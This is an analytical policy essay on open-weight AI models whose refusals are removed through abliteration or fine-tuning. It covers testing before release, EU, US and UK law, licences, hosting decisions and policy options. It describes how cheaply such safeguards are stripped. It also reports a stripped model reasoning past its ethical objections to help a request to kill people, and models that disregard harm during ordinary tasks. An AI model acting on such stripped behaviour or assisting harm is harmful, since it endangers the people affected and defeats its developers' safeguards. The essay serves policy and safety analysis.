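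Moonshot's comparison also doesn't measure tamper resistance. An attacker who trained the released model on hacking exercises might recover the missing 9.5 points quickly or hardly at all. Moonshot has both versions, so it could measure how much training it takes for the filtered one to catch up. That result would be more useful to other developers than the gap between the two scores.

### Testing the stripped model before release

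A developer who tests a model only as shipped may choose the wrong safeguards. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of dangerous questions in some field, and that filtering would reduce this to 20%. With its refusals in place, the model complies with 5% of dangerous requests, and without them it complies with 95%. Multiplying knowledge by compliance, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, gives these scores for effective dangerous capabilities:

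| Training data | As shipped | With refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Filtered | 0.01 | 0.19 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the filtered and unfiltered models look almost equally safe as released, and filtering seems to make a difference of only 0.03. The difference grows to 0.57 once someone removes the refusals. Any safeguard that works by limiting what a model knows will look unimportant as long as the refusals hold.

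The developer should therefore remove the refusals itself and measure what the resulting model can do. It should try several methods, since a single failed attempt proves little. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends tests that cover prompts, internal activity and weights. The developer should also measure each modified model's general ability, because a clumsy modification can make a model look harmless by damaging it. If the developer has filtered the training data, the modified model should have search tools and relevant documents during the test, as an attacker's copy would.

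When testing a model's abilities in the most dangerous fields, the developer should both remove its refusals and try to train in the skills it lacks. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before release. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. Outside testers should repeat the work where possible, because they have often broken defences that looked strong to the designers.

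The developer should also run the original and stripped versions on harmless tasks with hidden dangers, like the office tasks that Zhou and colleagues designed, because misuse tests don't measure how a stripped model treats people when nobody wants harm. A business that later installs a relabelled copy probably won't run this test.

Even thorough testing can cover only the modification methods that exist at the time. The weights will remain available as attackers find better methods and collect better training data, so the stripped model's score on release day is closer to a minimum than a maximum. If the stripped model falls just short of a dangerous level of capability, its developer should assume that somebody will eventually raise it to that level.

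## What do present laws and hosting rules say about modified models?

Legislators wrote most rules on advanced AI for the developers who train models, but the person who removes a model's refusals is usually someone else. As a result, someone who modifies an open-weight model can often publish it without having to test it or warn anyone. The main exceptions concern sexual images.

### Developers' duties in the European Union

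The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and makes it available in the EU under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that many.

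Under EU law, providers must document the model for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of open models can be exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. To qualify, they must publish the parameters and basic information about the model, offer the model for free, and let anyone use, change and share it. None of these basic duties requires providers to make a model refuse any request.

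The EU AI Act's safety duties for general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk", and open models are not exempt. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

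Some of these duties fit open-weight models poorly. Protecting the weights from theft makes little sense once the developer has published them, and a developer that can't monitor downloaded copies will learn of most incidents from other people, if at all. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

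A developer outside the EU can avoid these duties by clearly ruling out any use of its model there. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the provider.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who changes a model becomes the provider of the changed version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

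Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters took 10^25 operations to train, and someone removes its refusals by training it on a million tokens of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token.

- Threshold: 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations
- Refusal removal: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^6 ≈ 4 × 10^17 operations

The modification falls short of the threshold by a factor of about eight million. The modifier would have to train the model on roughly eight trillion tokens, instead of one million, to reach the threshold. Abliteration, which involves no training, falls even further short.

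Modifiers often can't find out or estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model. The Commission then sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models. The lower threshold is about 80,000 times the computing power used to remove refusals in the example.

The Commission chose this measure because modifications usually add training data, and more data means more computation. It expects a modification on this scale to change the model significantly, in ways the original developer couldn't have foreseen. The measure is a sensible way to detect that someone has taught a model a great deal, but it works badly for detecting the removal of refusals, which can take only a small amount of training, as Dombrowski and colleagues found with Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently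 meet the criterion, and may change its approach as the technology develops.

### Whether the broader test covers refusal removal

The compute threshold is only a guide, so a much smaller modification could in principle still meet the broader test. Abliteration usually leaves a model's generality and capabilities almost unchanged, so systemic risk is the only likely ground for treating the modifier as a provider.

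There is a reasonable argument that the broader test applies to removing a model's refusals. If a leading model has the knowledge to help with a biological attack but mostly refuses to, removing its refusals could greatly increase the danger to the public. The test is not limited to modifications that use a lot of computing power.

But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, which the model had before it was modified. The Commission also says modifiers should be responsible because the original developer couldn't foresee the change in risk. But any developer of an open-weight model can foresee that somebody will remove its refusals. On that reasoning, the developer should consider refusal removal in its risk assessment, and the modifier has no separate duty.

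The Commission's FAQ is narrower than its guidelines. Under the FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither document is binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For now, someone who removes a model's refusals is probably not its provider. Malicious fine-tuning might meet the guidelines' broader test more easily because it is meant to raise the model's capabilities.

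Treating people who modify models as providers might not achieve much. Someone who became the provider of a modified systemic-risk model would have to notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties, which few hobbyists could carry out. Most modified models are much smaller. If their makers published them under an open licence, they would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the data used for the modification, neither of which protects anyone from misuse.

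Hosting a model doesn't make a platform its provider. In the Commission's example, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider, so Hugging Face doesn't take on a provider's duties for the models it stores.

### The EU ban on abusive image systems

In July 2026 the European Union added a ban to the AI Act that could cover removing a model's refusals at any scale. The ban concerns AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The amendment took effect on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but the ban has applied only since 2 December (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*).

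EU law bans putting a system on the market if its intended purpose is to produce such material. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack reasonable safeguards against it. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that this second rule covers general-purpose generators as well as purpose-built "nudifier" apps. The law's introductory text lists refusal training among the possible safeguards, along with cleaning the training data and filtering users' requests and the system's outputs.

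Suppose somebody takes an image generator that refuses to undress people in photographs, removes the refusals and publishes the result for making adult art. The intended purpose is lawful, but the modified generator can produce the banned images with no further changes. Unless other safeguards remain, the second rule seems to cover it. The Act's general exclusion for open-source systems wouldn't exempt it, because the exclusion doesn't apply to systems that fall under the Act's prohibitions, as Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) explains.

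The original developer's obligations are harder to work out. If refusal removal counts as a significant technical modification, the developer's safeguards need to work only until someone changes the model. If it doesn't count, the safeguards may have to withstand the change, which no developer can currently guarantee. One could argue that it counts because it alters the model's parameters, or that it doesn't because automated tools have made it quick and easy. According to the law's introduction, which mentions open-source releases in particular, developers should correct misuse only as far as is reasonable for the way they released the system. That should help developers who can't withdraw a model once they have published it.

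The ban applies to "AI systems", and the Act treats a system as more than a model, so a file of parameters with no program to run it may not qualify as one. However, the reference to open-source releases suggests that legislators didn't mean to exclude all such releases.

For users, the ban depends on purpose. Using a system to make the banned material breaks the rule even if the system is lawful and well protected, but using an unprotected system to make lawful images does not. The ban doesn't cover hacking or weapons, so it has little effect on most text models with their refusals removed.

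### Federal and state rules in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. The order told federal agencies to design, by August, a voluntary framework for developers of the most advanced models to engage with the government before release (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* adds that the order disclaims any authority to require licences or permits for developing or distributing models. The order therefore doesn't require anyone to get federal permission before publishing a modified model.

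The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use AI agents to access data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. These prosecutions rely on existing laws, which apply whether or not the model was modified. They would cover someone who modified a model and carried out an attack with it. If that person had only published the model, prosecutors would presumably have to show that they were involved in someone else's crime.

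Federal model testing is also voluntary. CAISI has agreements with major developers to test their models before release for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models. CAISI can also download and test open-weight models on its own, as it did with GLM-5.2, but its findings impose no duties on people who modify those models.

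California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. As enacted in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The total includes later fine-tuning, but developers must themselves have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. Removing refusals in the example above took about 240 million times less. New York's law also targets large developers. Neither law seems likely to apply to a hobbyist who modifies someone else's model.

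Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would temporarily override some state AI laws. The bill could weaken the original developers' duties, but it would change little for those who modify models, because the state laws hardly affect them.

The Republican chairs of two House committees have focused on where models come from. On 20 November 2026, they called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Their report isn't law. If Congress or the government followed it, the rule would bar federal contractors from using an unmodified Kimi model, but not an abliterated version of OpenAI's gpt-oss. A contractor might also break the rule unknowingly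 by buying a relabelled copy of a Chinese model, such as the startup Abliteration's version of GLM-5.3.

### The United Kingdom's offence for image generators

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, a definition broad enough to cover a model's weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force that June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed this offence as not yet in force anywhere in the UK.

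The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that offenders train ordinary image generators on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Some then sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and reports such material, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It was already illegal to make or possess the images, but not the models that produce them.

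The offence depends on whether someone made or adapted the model to create abuse images, regardless of how much computing power they used, so a few minutes of training could be enough. A developer whose general-purpose generator is later misused has not made it for that purpose, and the government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

Someone who removes the refusals from an image generator to make lawful adult pictures probably doesn't commit the offence either, even if the modified generator could also produce abuse images. That might change if they removed only the refusals that concerned children, or offered the model on a forum for people who trade abuse images, because prosecutors would then have evidence of the purpose. The Act also covers things adapted for "facilitating" the creation of such images, and courts may have to decide whether this covers a model whose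 maker knew about the misuse and didn't care.

People charged with possessing or supplying a model have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was for. The Act also protects investigators, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom. The government has a separate power to permit other organisations to hold such models for testing. Without permission, safety researchers who possess such a model may be committing an offence even if their motive is good.

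An internet company that hosts a user's model commits no offence if it didn't know what the model was and promptly removes it or blocks access on finding out. Once the offence is in force, a host will find it much harder to ignore a model whose title advertises abuse images than one labelled only as uncensored.

Under a similar rule, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply tools for creating fake nude images. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that the Act also criminalises developing or making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. If that offence depends on what a chatbot produces, it could cover a text model with its refusals removed, whatever its maker intended. The firm also reports that ministers can now make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content.

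### What model licences allow

GLM-5.3's MIT licence lets people remove the model's refusals without breaking their agreement with Z.ai. Some other developers use more restrictive licences, but EU rules give them a reason to be cautious about doing so.

To keep the open-source exemptions, a developer must let anyone alter the model without payment or other restrictions. But the Commission accepts specific safety terms that limit use in areas where it would seriously endanger the public, provided they are proportionate and don't single out particular groups of users. So a developer could probably forbid people from using a model to design weapons. A clause against removing refusals would restrict modification, so the developer might lose its exemptions.

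This matters least for the most powerful models. Providers of models with systemic risk can't use the exemptions, so they could forbid users from removing refusals without losing anything under these rules.

A licence is only useful if somebody enforces it. The developer would have to identify the modifier, who may be working under a pseudonym in another country, and decide that a lawsuit is worth the cost. A breach may be more useful as grounds for asking a platform to remove a modified model. Neither a lawsuit nor a removal request is likely to stop a criminal who never publishes their modified model.

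### Hugging Face's decisions

Hosting platforms can act on modified models that no law prohibits. Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking but left up another abliterated version by the same maker.

The simplest explanation is that Hugging Face objects to models that people advertise for attacks but tolerates models that have had their refusals removed more generally, at least behind a page of conditions. That would resemble the UK's approach to image generators. But the company may have responded to a complaint about one model and not the other, or the version that was taken down may have differed in more than its title.

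If the platform removed the model because of its title, the maker can easily get around the rule by uploading the same parameters under a blander name. The rule may still do some good, since a title that advertises hacking attracts people who want to hack. Removing the model makes it harder for beginners to find, though copies usually survive elsewhere. But a platform can learn little from a title about how capable the model is. A version of GLM-5.3 with a neutral name could help an attacker far more than a small model called a hacking tool.

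Access conditions are a weak barrier if a user only has to click to accept them. They would work better with identity checks. The European Commission considers such checks compatible with an open-source licence as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. A developer can therefore check who is downloading its model and still keep its open-source exemptions in the EU.

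### Which rules distinguish refusal removal from building for harm

| Rule | What it depends on | Removing refusals in general | Building a model for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for providers | A significant change, usually with a third of the original compute | Probably not covered | Covered only if the change is significant |
| EU ban on abusive image systems | Intended purpose or missing safeguards | Covered if the system can readily make the banned material | Covered for that material |
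| US executive order | Use of AI in computer crime | Not covered | Not covered until someone uses it in a crime |
| California's frontier-model law | More than 10^26 operations by the developer | Not covered | Not covered below that amount |
| UK image-generator offence | What the model was made or adapted for | Probably not covered | Covered for child abuse images |
| MIT licence | Almost nothing | Allowed | Allowed |
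| Hugging Face's decisions on GLM-5.3 | Possibly the advertised purpose | One version left up, with conditions | One version removed |

The UK offence distinguishes the two most clearly. The EU ban also distinguishes them but can prohibit both, since someone who modifies a system without a harmful purpose may still leave it without safeguards. Both rules are about images. For text models that help with hacking or weapons, the table's only sign of such a distinction is Hugging Face's unexplained choice between two versions of GLM-5.3.

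None of these rules deals well with a model whose modification accidentally made it disregard harm. If its maker used very little computing power and wanted a better coding assistant, the model would fall below every compute threshold and pass any test of its maker's purpose. It may still refuse most harmful requests, yet it could do more damage in an office than a model whose refusals someone had openly removed.

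## How should policy treat each kind of modification?

A rule on modified models can depend on a model's capabilities, how somebody changed it, what they say it is for, what they disclose about it, who hosts it, or how people use it. These choices affect different people, since a limit on capability applies mainly to the companies that train large models and a ban on removing refusals mostly to hobbyists. Most published proposals combine several kinds of rule, but they rarely separate models that have lost their refusals from models that are indifferent to harm.

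### Limits on releasing capable models

Nobody can recall published weights, so if a model without refusals could help an amateur kill thousands of people, a rule has to take effect before the developer publishes the model.

Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written after that statement, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he expected open release of models at that level to cause about 100,000 more deaths a year than keeping them behind good safeguards.

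Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a huge disaster. Greenblatt estimated that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and thought such releases would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%.

- At 0.1%: 0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year
- At 0.33%: 0.0033 × 30 million ≈ 100,000 deaths a year

His total therefore requires a probability of about 0.3%, or some pandemics deadlier than COVID-19. He called the estimate quite uncertain, because it depends on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

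Despite this estimate, Greenblatt advised people who worry most about losing control of AI not to campaign against such releases. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and thought open weights would reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and showing the public what AI can do. He still supported a limit in principle, because he expected open release to become harmful on balance once models could significantly speed up AI research or sustain and copy themselves without human help.

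A commenter objected that safety researchers mostly use small open models, so they would lose little if the largest models stayed closed. Greenblatt expected researchers to move to larger models. Most published experiments on refusal removal still use models far smaller than the leading ones, which supports the commenter's objection.

*How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) set the limit much lower and made no exception for open models. Harris, a former Meta employee, wanted developers to register any model that met one of several criteria, such as having more than ten billion parameters or costing more than $100,000 to train. Harris also wanted to pause new open releases until removing a model's safety features took nearly as much effort as training a similar model from scratch. No developer can meet that condition today. For example, Vonk put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's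 safeguards at about $1,200. The ten-billion-parameter limit is also a poor measure of danger, because it would cover models that people run on good home computers.

A tiered system would be less blunt. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggest that developers might release some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. They note that OpenAI tested gpt-oss for malicious use before releasing it, but that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. With a shared standard, the public would no longer have to rely on each developer's own judgement.

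However, a single capable developer outside the rule can defeat it. In July 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on using Chinese open models in the United States. Law-abiding American companies would comply, but criminals could still download the weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with an open letter arguing that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without paying frontier prices. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones.

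A limit could still delay attackers. Few companies can train a leading model, so an agreement among a few governments would cover most of them. Even a delay of several months would help defenders, who could use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as good.

### Testing with the refusals removed

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, supports open weights but wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before release and publish the results. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is very capable, he thinks the developer should restrict access or not release it at all.

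Few developers report anything like this. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025 for five kinds of protection. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, and one, OpenAI, described tests of tampering. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, staged release, or ways to trace copies. Some may have done these things without reporting them.

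Nearly every model will fail the first part of Hadley's test, since tampering defeated all 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tried, so the decision will depend on capability. In effect, his proposal sets a capability limit for the stripped model rather than the original, and the stripped model is the right one to measure. Hosts and business customers could also use the published results to judge how far to rely on the model's refusals.

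Casper and colleagues concentrate on what engineers can do, because lawmakers can't usefully require a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. They suggest, among other things, releasing a model in stages. For example, a developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and let users run the rest, then publish everything after seeing how people used it. The developer might discover misuse while it could still change its plans. But attackers who expect a full release can wait for it, and a determined one may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

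Their paper deliberately leaves non-technical policy aside, so it doesn't settle who should stop a release when the test results are bad. A developer that profits from the release has an incentive to interpret borderline results generously. An outside body with the power to block publication would be more credible, but it would need staff who could repeat the tests.

Testing would be a heavy burden for university groups and small companies, so it makes sense to require it only for models near the frontier, where it costs little compared with training. The requirement wouldn't affect copies of models already released, but regulators could still fine a developer that hid a bad result.

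### A ban on removing refusals

In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of abliterated models. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said it was frightening how readily available the models were, according to NPR. Neither Harris nor Hadley asks for a ban on all refusal removal, though that would be an obvious response.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann argued for keeping unrestricted models available to everyone because otherwise only the powerful would have them. He also told NPR that letting a few companies set the limits created "a stifling intellectual climate". (NEWSru.co.il's *В Индии найден мертвым создатель инструмента для снятия ограничений с моделей ИИ* (2026) reported his death on 2 December.)

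MCML's *Digdeep Podcast* (2026), from a German machine-learning research centre, discusses how mechanisms that protect people from misinformation and harmful content can also be used for censorship. Many lawful uses, such as writing fiction or asking political questions, harm nobody. Access is also unequal, because developers can keep helpful-only versions that the public can't use.

Weidmann's case is strong for models that can do little damage, but it doesn't show that everyone should have every model without refusals. The victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic get no say in whether to accept the risk. Giving a dangerous tool to more people may make power more equal, but it also lets more people misuse it.

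Andy Arditi and colleagues, whose research led to abliteration, acknowledged in their 2024 paper that their method made it slightly easier to remove safeguards from open models. They didn't think it substantially changed the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already do the same. But they also warned that misuse could become a significant risk in the near future as models improved. These views are consistent if the danger comes mainly from what a model can do rather than from any one way of removing its refusals.

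A ban would also be nearly impossible to enforce against people who keep their models private. The Irish Times reports that the Financial Times removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Police have no practical way to detect this on a home computer. The ban would mainly restrain people who publish their work or have a reputation to lose, including safety researchers who study how refusals fail.

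### Models made for attacks

A narrower rule would allow general refusal removal but prohibit making or selling a model for attacks. The UK has taken this approach with image generators, and Hugging Face may already follow a similar one. NPR reports that the International AI Safety Report also mentions that hosting platforms could limit access to models trained specifically for "harmful purposes."

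The rule is hard to apply in cybersecurity because lawful and criminal customers often want the same product. According to Wright, the startup Abliteration advertised its version of GLM-5.3 for "offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing work other models refuse to do". Red teaming means attacking a system, usually with permission, to find its weaknesses. The advertisement would suit an honest security company but might also attract criminals.

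Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as where the seller advertised, what customers said they wanted, and whether the seller helped them choose victims. Courts are used to inferring purpose from facts like these. A hosting platform that has only a title and a short description will misjudge purpose more often.

A ban on selling models for attacks would make it riskier to trade them openly. Criminals who can't modify a model themselves have to find a seller, and a seller who can't advertise will reach fewer of them. The ban would not affect a skilled group that modifies its own model in secret.

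### A duty to warn

People who disagree about restricting models may still agree on disclosure. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, opposed licensing model development but supported rules to ensure that users have the information they need. Howard also wanted to require anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it.

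A duty to warn could require anyone who publishes or sells a modified model to name the original model, describe how they changed it, summarise any data they trained it on, and say whether they removed its refusals. The maker normally knows all of this. The duty shouldn't require them to say whether the model is indifferent to harm, because someone who made it indifferent by accident would honestly say no.

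A business that read the label could add its own protections or choose a different model. Without a label, it may have to rely on general warnings, such as the law firm Akerman's alert about which business uses of AI are exposed to refusal removal.

The labeling duty would protect people from makers who are honest but careless, even though dishonest sellers will lie or leave the label off. A false label could also give an injured customer grounds to sue. The duty would be a small burden on lawful makers. Some may have good reasons to keep their training data private, such as when it includes medical records, but a short description of the kind of data could be enough.

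Warnings also need to stay with a model when people copy it, since someone who repackages the weights can omit the description. Three accounts produced about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, so a platform could keep many of the warnings attached by checking only a few prolific accounts. It couldn't do the same for copies on other sites or private drives.

### Hosts and paid access

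Hadley wants inference providers, the companies that run models for other people, to make proportionate checks on customers who use models with their safeguards removed at scale. Harris would make hosting platforms and cloud companies partly liable for misuse of the models they host. He also wants sellers of powerful AI hardware and cloud services to check who their customers are, as banks do.

Even a company that markets its models on their lack of refusals can enforce some limits. A spokesperson for Abliteration told Wright (2026) that its models won't generate text describing self-harm or child sexual abuse material. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* reports that the company launched the cheaper version in October 2026, while website owners were rushing to fix two newly disclosed flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites.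 A host could temporarily block requests to exploit such flaws, or allow them only for customers it had checked, but nobody can impose those limits on downloaded copies.

Selling access to a stripped model therefore isn't necessarily worse than giving away its weights. It lets people without powerful hardware use the model, but the company can also see what they are doing, and the danger is greater when it chooses not to look. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. The voluntary federal checks introduced in August 2026 wouldn't change this, because they exempt all open-source models.

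Duties on hosts can reduce users' privacy. A security tester may not want another company to read a client's code, and a person with an embarrassing medical question may not want to show identification. Rules that are too strict could push such people towards private copies, which nobody monitors. Hadley's condition that customers be operating at scale would exempt most of them, though a serious attacker may need only a few sessions.

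Criminals could use a host in a country with weaker rules, or rent ordinary servers and install the model themselves. A cloud company can't easily tell what a customer is running without inspecting private data. Identity checks would at least give investigators a record if an attack followed.

### Penalties for harmful use

Howard mainly proposed regulating uses rather than models. He argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never cause harm. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is to let people reach the model only through a narrow service. But whoever controls the full model then has much more power than everyone else. Rivals and criminals will try to steal the weights, and stopping the weights from spreading could require surveillance of personal computers.

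He preferred to hold people liable for the harm they do with AI, and to protect the places and equipment where misuse could be dangerous, such as chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA. These measures don't depend on how many copies of a model exist or whether someone has modified it. They also leave researchers and novelists free to use whatever models they like.

Greenblatt worries far more about AI than Howard does, but he also favours protecting these bottlenecks. He thinks screening DNA orders and checking who places them could remove most of the risk from amateurs using AI to make bioweapons. He doesn't expect this to be enough once models can help substantially with advanced bioweapons research.

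Events since 2023 have made Howard's worry about concentrated power more concrete. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of defenders it selected, who then had access to hacking abilities that everyone else lacked. That may have been the safest choice at the time, but it created the kind of imbalance Howard described.

Even if training a model harms nobody, publishing it can foreseeably help people cause harm that no court can put right. Howard therefore went too far in concluding that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity" because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Prison will hardly deter someone who expects to die in an attack, and a person who releases a virus can't compensate the victims. Liability for use works much better for ordinary fraud, where prison may deter someone who hopes to enjoy the money, or for a company whose careless use of an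 agent injures a customer.

### Six cases

The table applies five of these rules to six kinds of model. Laws on harmful use would apply to any of the six once somebody caused harm with it.

| Model | Capability limit on release | Ban on refusal removal | Ban on models made for attacks | Duty to warn | Duties on hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refusal-stripped chat model | Allows it | Prohibits it | Allows it | Requires a label | Few or none |
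| Frontier-scale refusal-stripped model | Could have stopped the original release | Prohibits it | Allows it if its purpose is general | Requires a label | Customer checks |
| Model built and sold for attacks | Depends on its ability | Misses it if it never had refusals | Prohibits it | Adds little | Host must refuse to run it |
| Harm-indifferent model passed off as ordinary | Misses it if it is weak | Misses it if nobody removed its refusals | Misses it | Requires the maker to disclose the changes | Little effect unless the host tests it |
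| Helpful-only model kept in a laboratory | Doesn't apply without a release | Doesn't apply, since it never had refusals | Allows it | Staff already know | Don't apply |
| Model released with almost no safeguards | Applies in full | Misses it | Allows it | Misses it unless it also covers original developers | Customer checks, if they depend on capability |

A ban on removing refusals is the wrong policy for small chat models. Llama 3.2 1B without its refusals, for example, contains too little knowledge to help an attacker much, and many people have harmless reasons to want it. A label is enough when adults download the model for themselves. A company that puts the same model into a companion app has a greater responsibility, because some users may be lonely or suicidal and the model may no longer discourage them from harming themselves.

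For the frontier-scale model, the most important decision comes before anyone modifies it. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026) reports that suppressing refusals in four families of open-weight models cut their refusal rates on harmful agent tasks to between 0% and 3%, while largely preserving their abilities. A regulator should therefore assess the original model as if it had no refusals. If the weights are already public, the regulator can still require hosts to check customers. Platforms could also put copies with refusals removed behind identity checks, which would stop some casual users but not people who know where else to find them.

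WormGPT, which was sold for attacks, is a case for a rule based on a model's purpose. If it ran on a model that never had refusals, as its seller's claim implies, a ban on removing refusals wouldn't have applied. A capability limit might not have covered it either, since a weak model can still write convincing scam messages.

A rule on modification fails most clearly when a model is released with almost no safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released, refused none of the tasks in AISI's cyber tests. A ban on removing refusals would allow this model but prohibit an abliterated copy that behaved the same way on those tasks. Worse, a developer could avoid any trouble over stripped versions of its model by never training it to refuse. A duty to warn that covered original developers would be more useful here, because they would have to tell businesses not to rely on the model's refusals.

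Helpful-only models need different treatment, because a law against every model that doesn't refuse harmful requests would prevent the tests Hadley wants. The main risks are theft and misuse by staff. Developers can reduce these by limiting access and keeping records, with stricter controls for more capable models. They could also let outside safety researchers use the models under supervision. This would partly answer Weidmann's complaint about unequal access, and Greenblatt thinks better access of this kind would substantially weaken his own argument for open weights.

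A capability limit helps least against a harm-indifferent model passed off as ordinary. Such a model may be no better at hacking than hundreds of others, yet it could injure someone while doing an innocent office task. A duty to warn wouldn't prevent this, but a label disclosing that the model was trained on harmful answers would give businesses a reason to test it before connecting it to anything important. If the maker knew the model was dangerous and sold it as a normal assistant, ordinary liability for selling a defective product might also apply.

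### Can a regulator tell the kinds apart?

A regulator that has the original model could usually identify a version with its refusals stripped out. Anthropic's researchers abliterated GLM-5.3 and gave both versions three standard tests of refusal. Wright reports that the original scored about 90% on each, while the stripped version scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Even a crude test would detect a gap that large.

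Telling a refusal-stripped model from an indifferent one is much harder. Anthropic published part of the stripped model's written reasoning about a request for help to "kill people". The model went through ethical reasons not to help, set them aside and decided to assist. A reader of this reasoning would conclude that the model still recognised harm, but might think it was indifferent after seeing only the answer. Since the recognition didn't change the outcome, neither the reasoning nor the answer can establish how the model would treat people when nobody had asked for harm.

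To find out, the regulator would need to test the model on many kinds of harmless tasks that have a harmful shortcut, since a narrow test could miss the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. A maker who knew the test could also train the model to pass it.

Errors would add up quickly across thousands of models. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 2% of 1,000 modified models are indifferent to harm, and a test detects 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The test would miss 4 indifferent models and wrongly flag 49 others.

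- Indifferent models flagged: 20 × 0.80 = 16
- Other models flagged: 980 × 0.05 = 49

Only about a quarter of the 65 flagged models would be indifferent, and the test would miss four other indifferent models. The test would be accurate enough to choose models for closer examination, but not to ban them or prosecute their makers.

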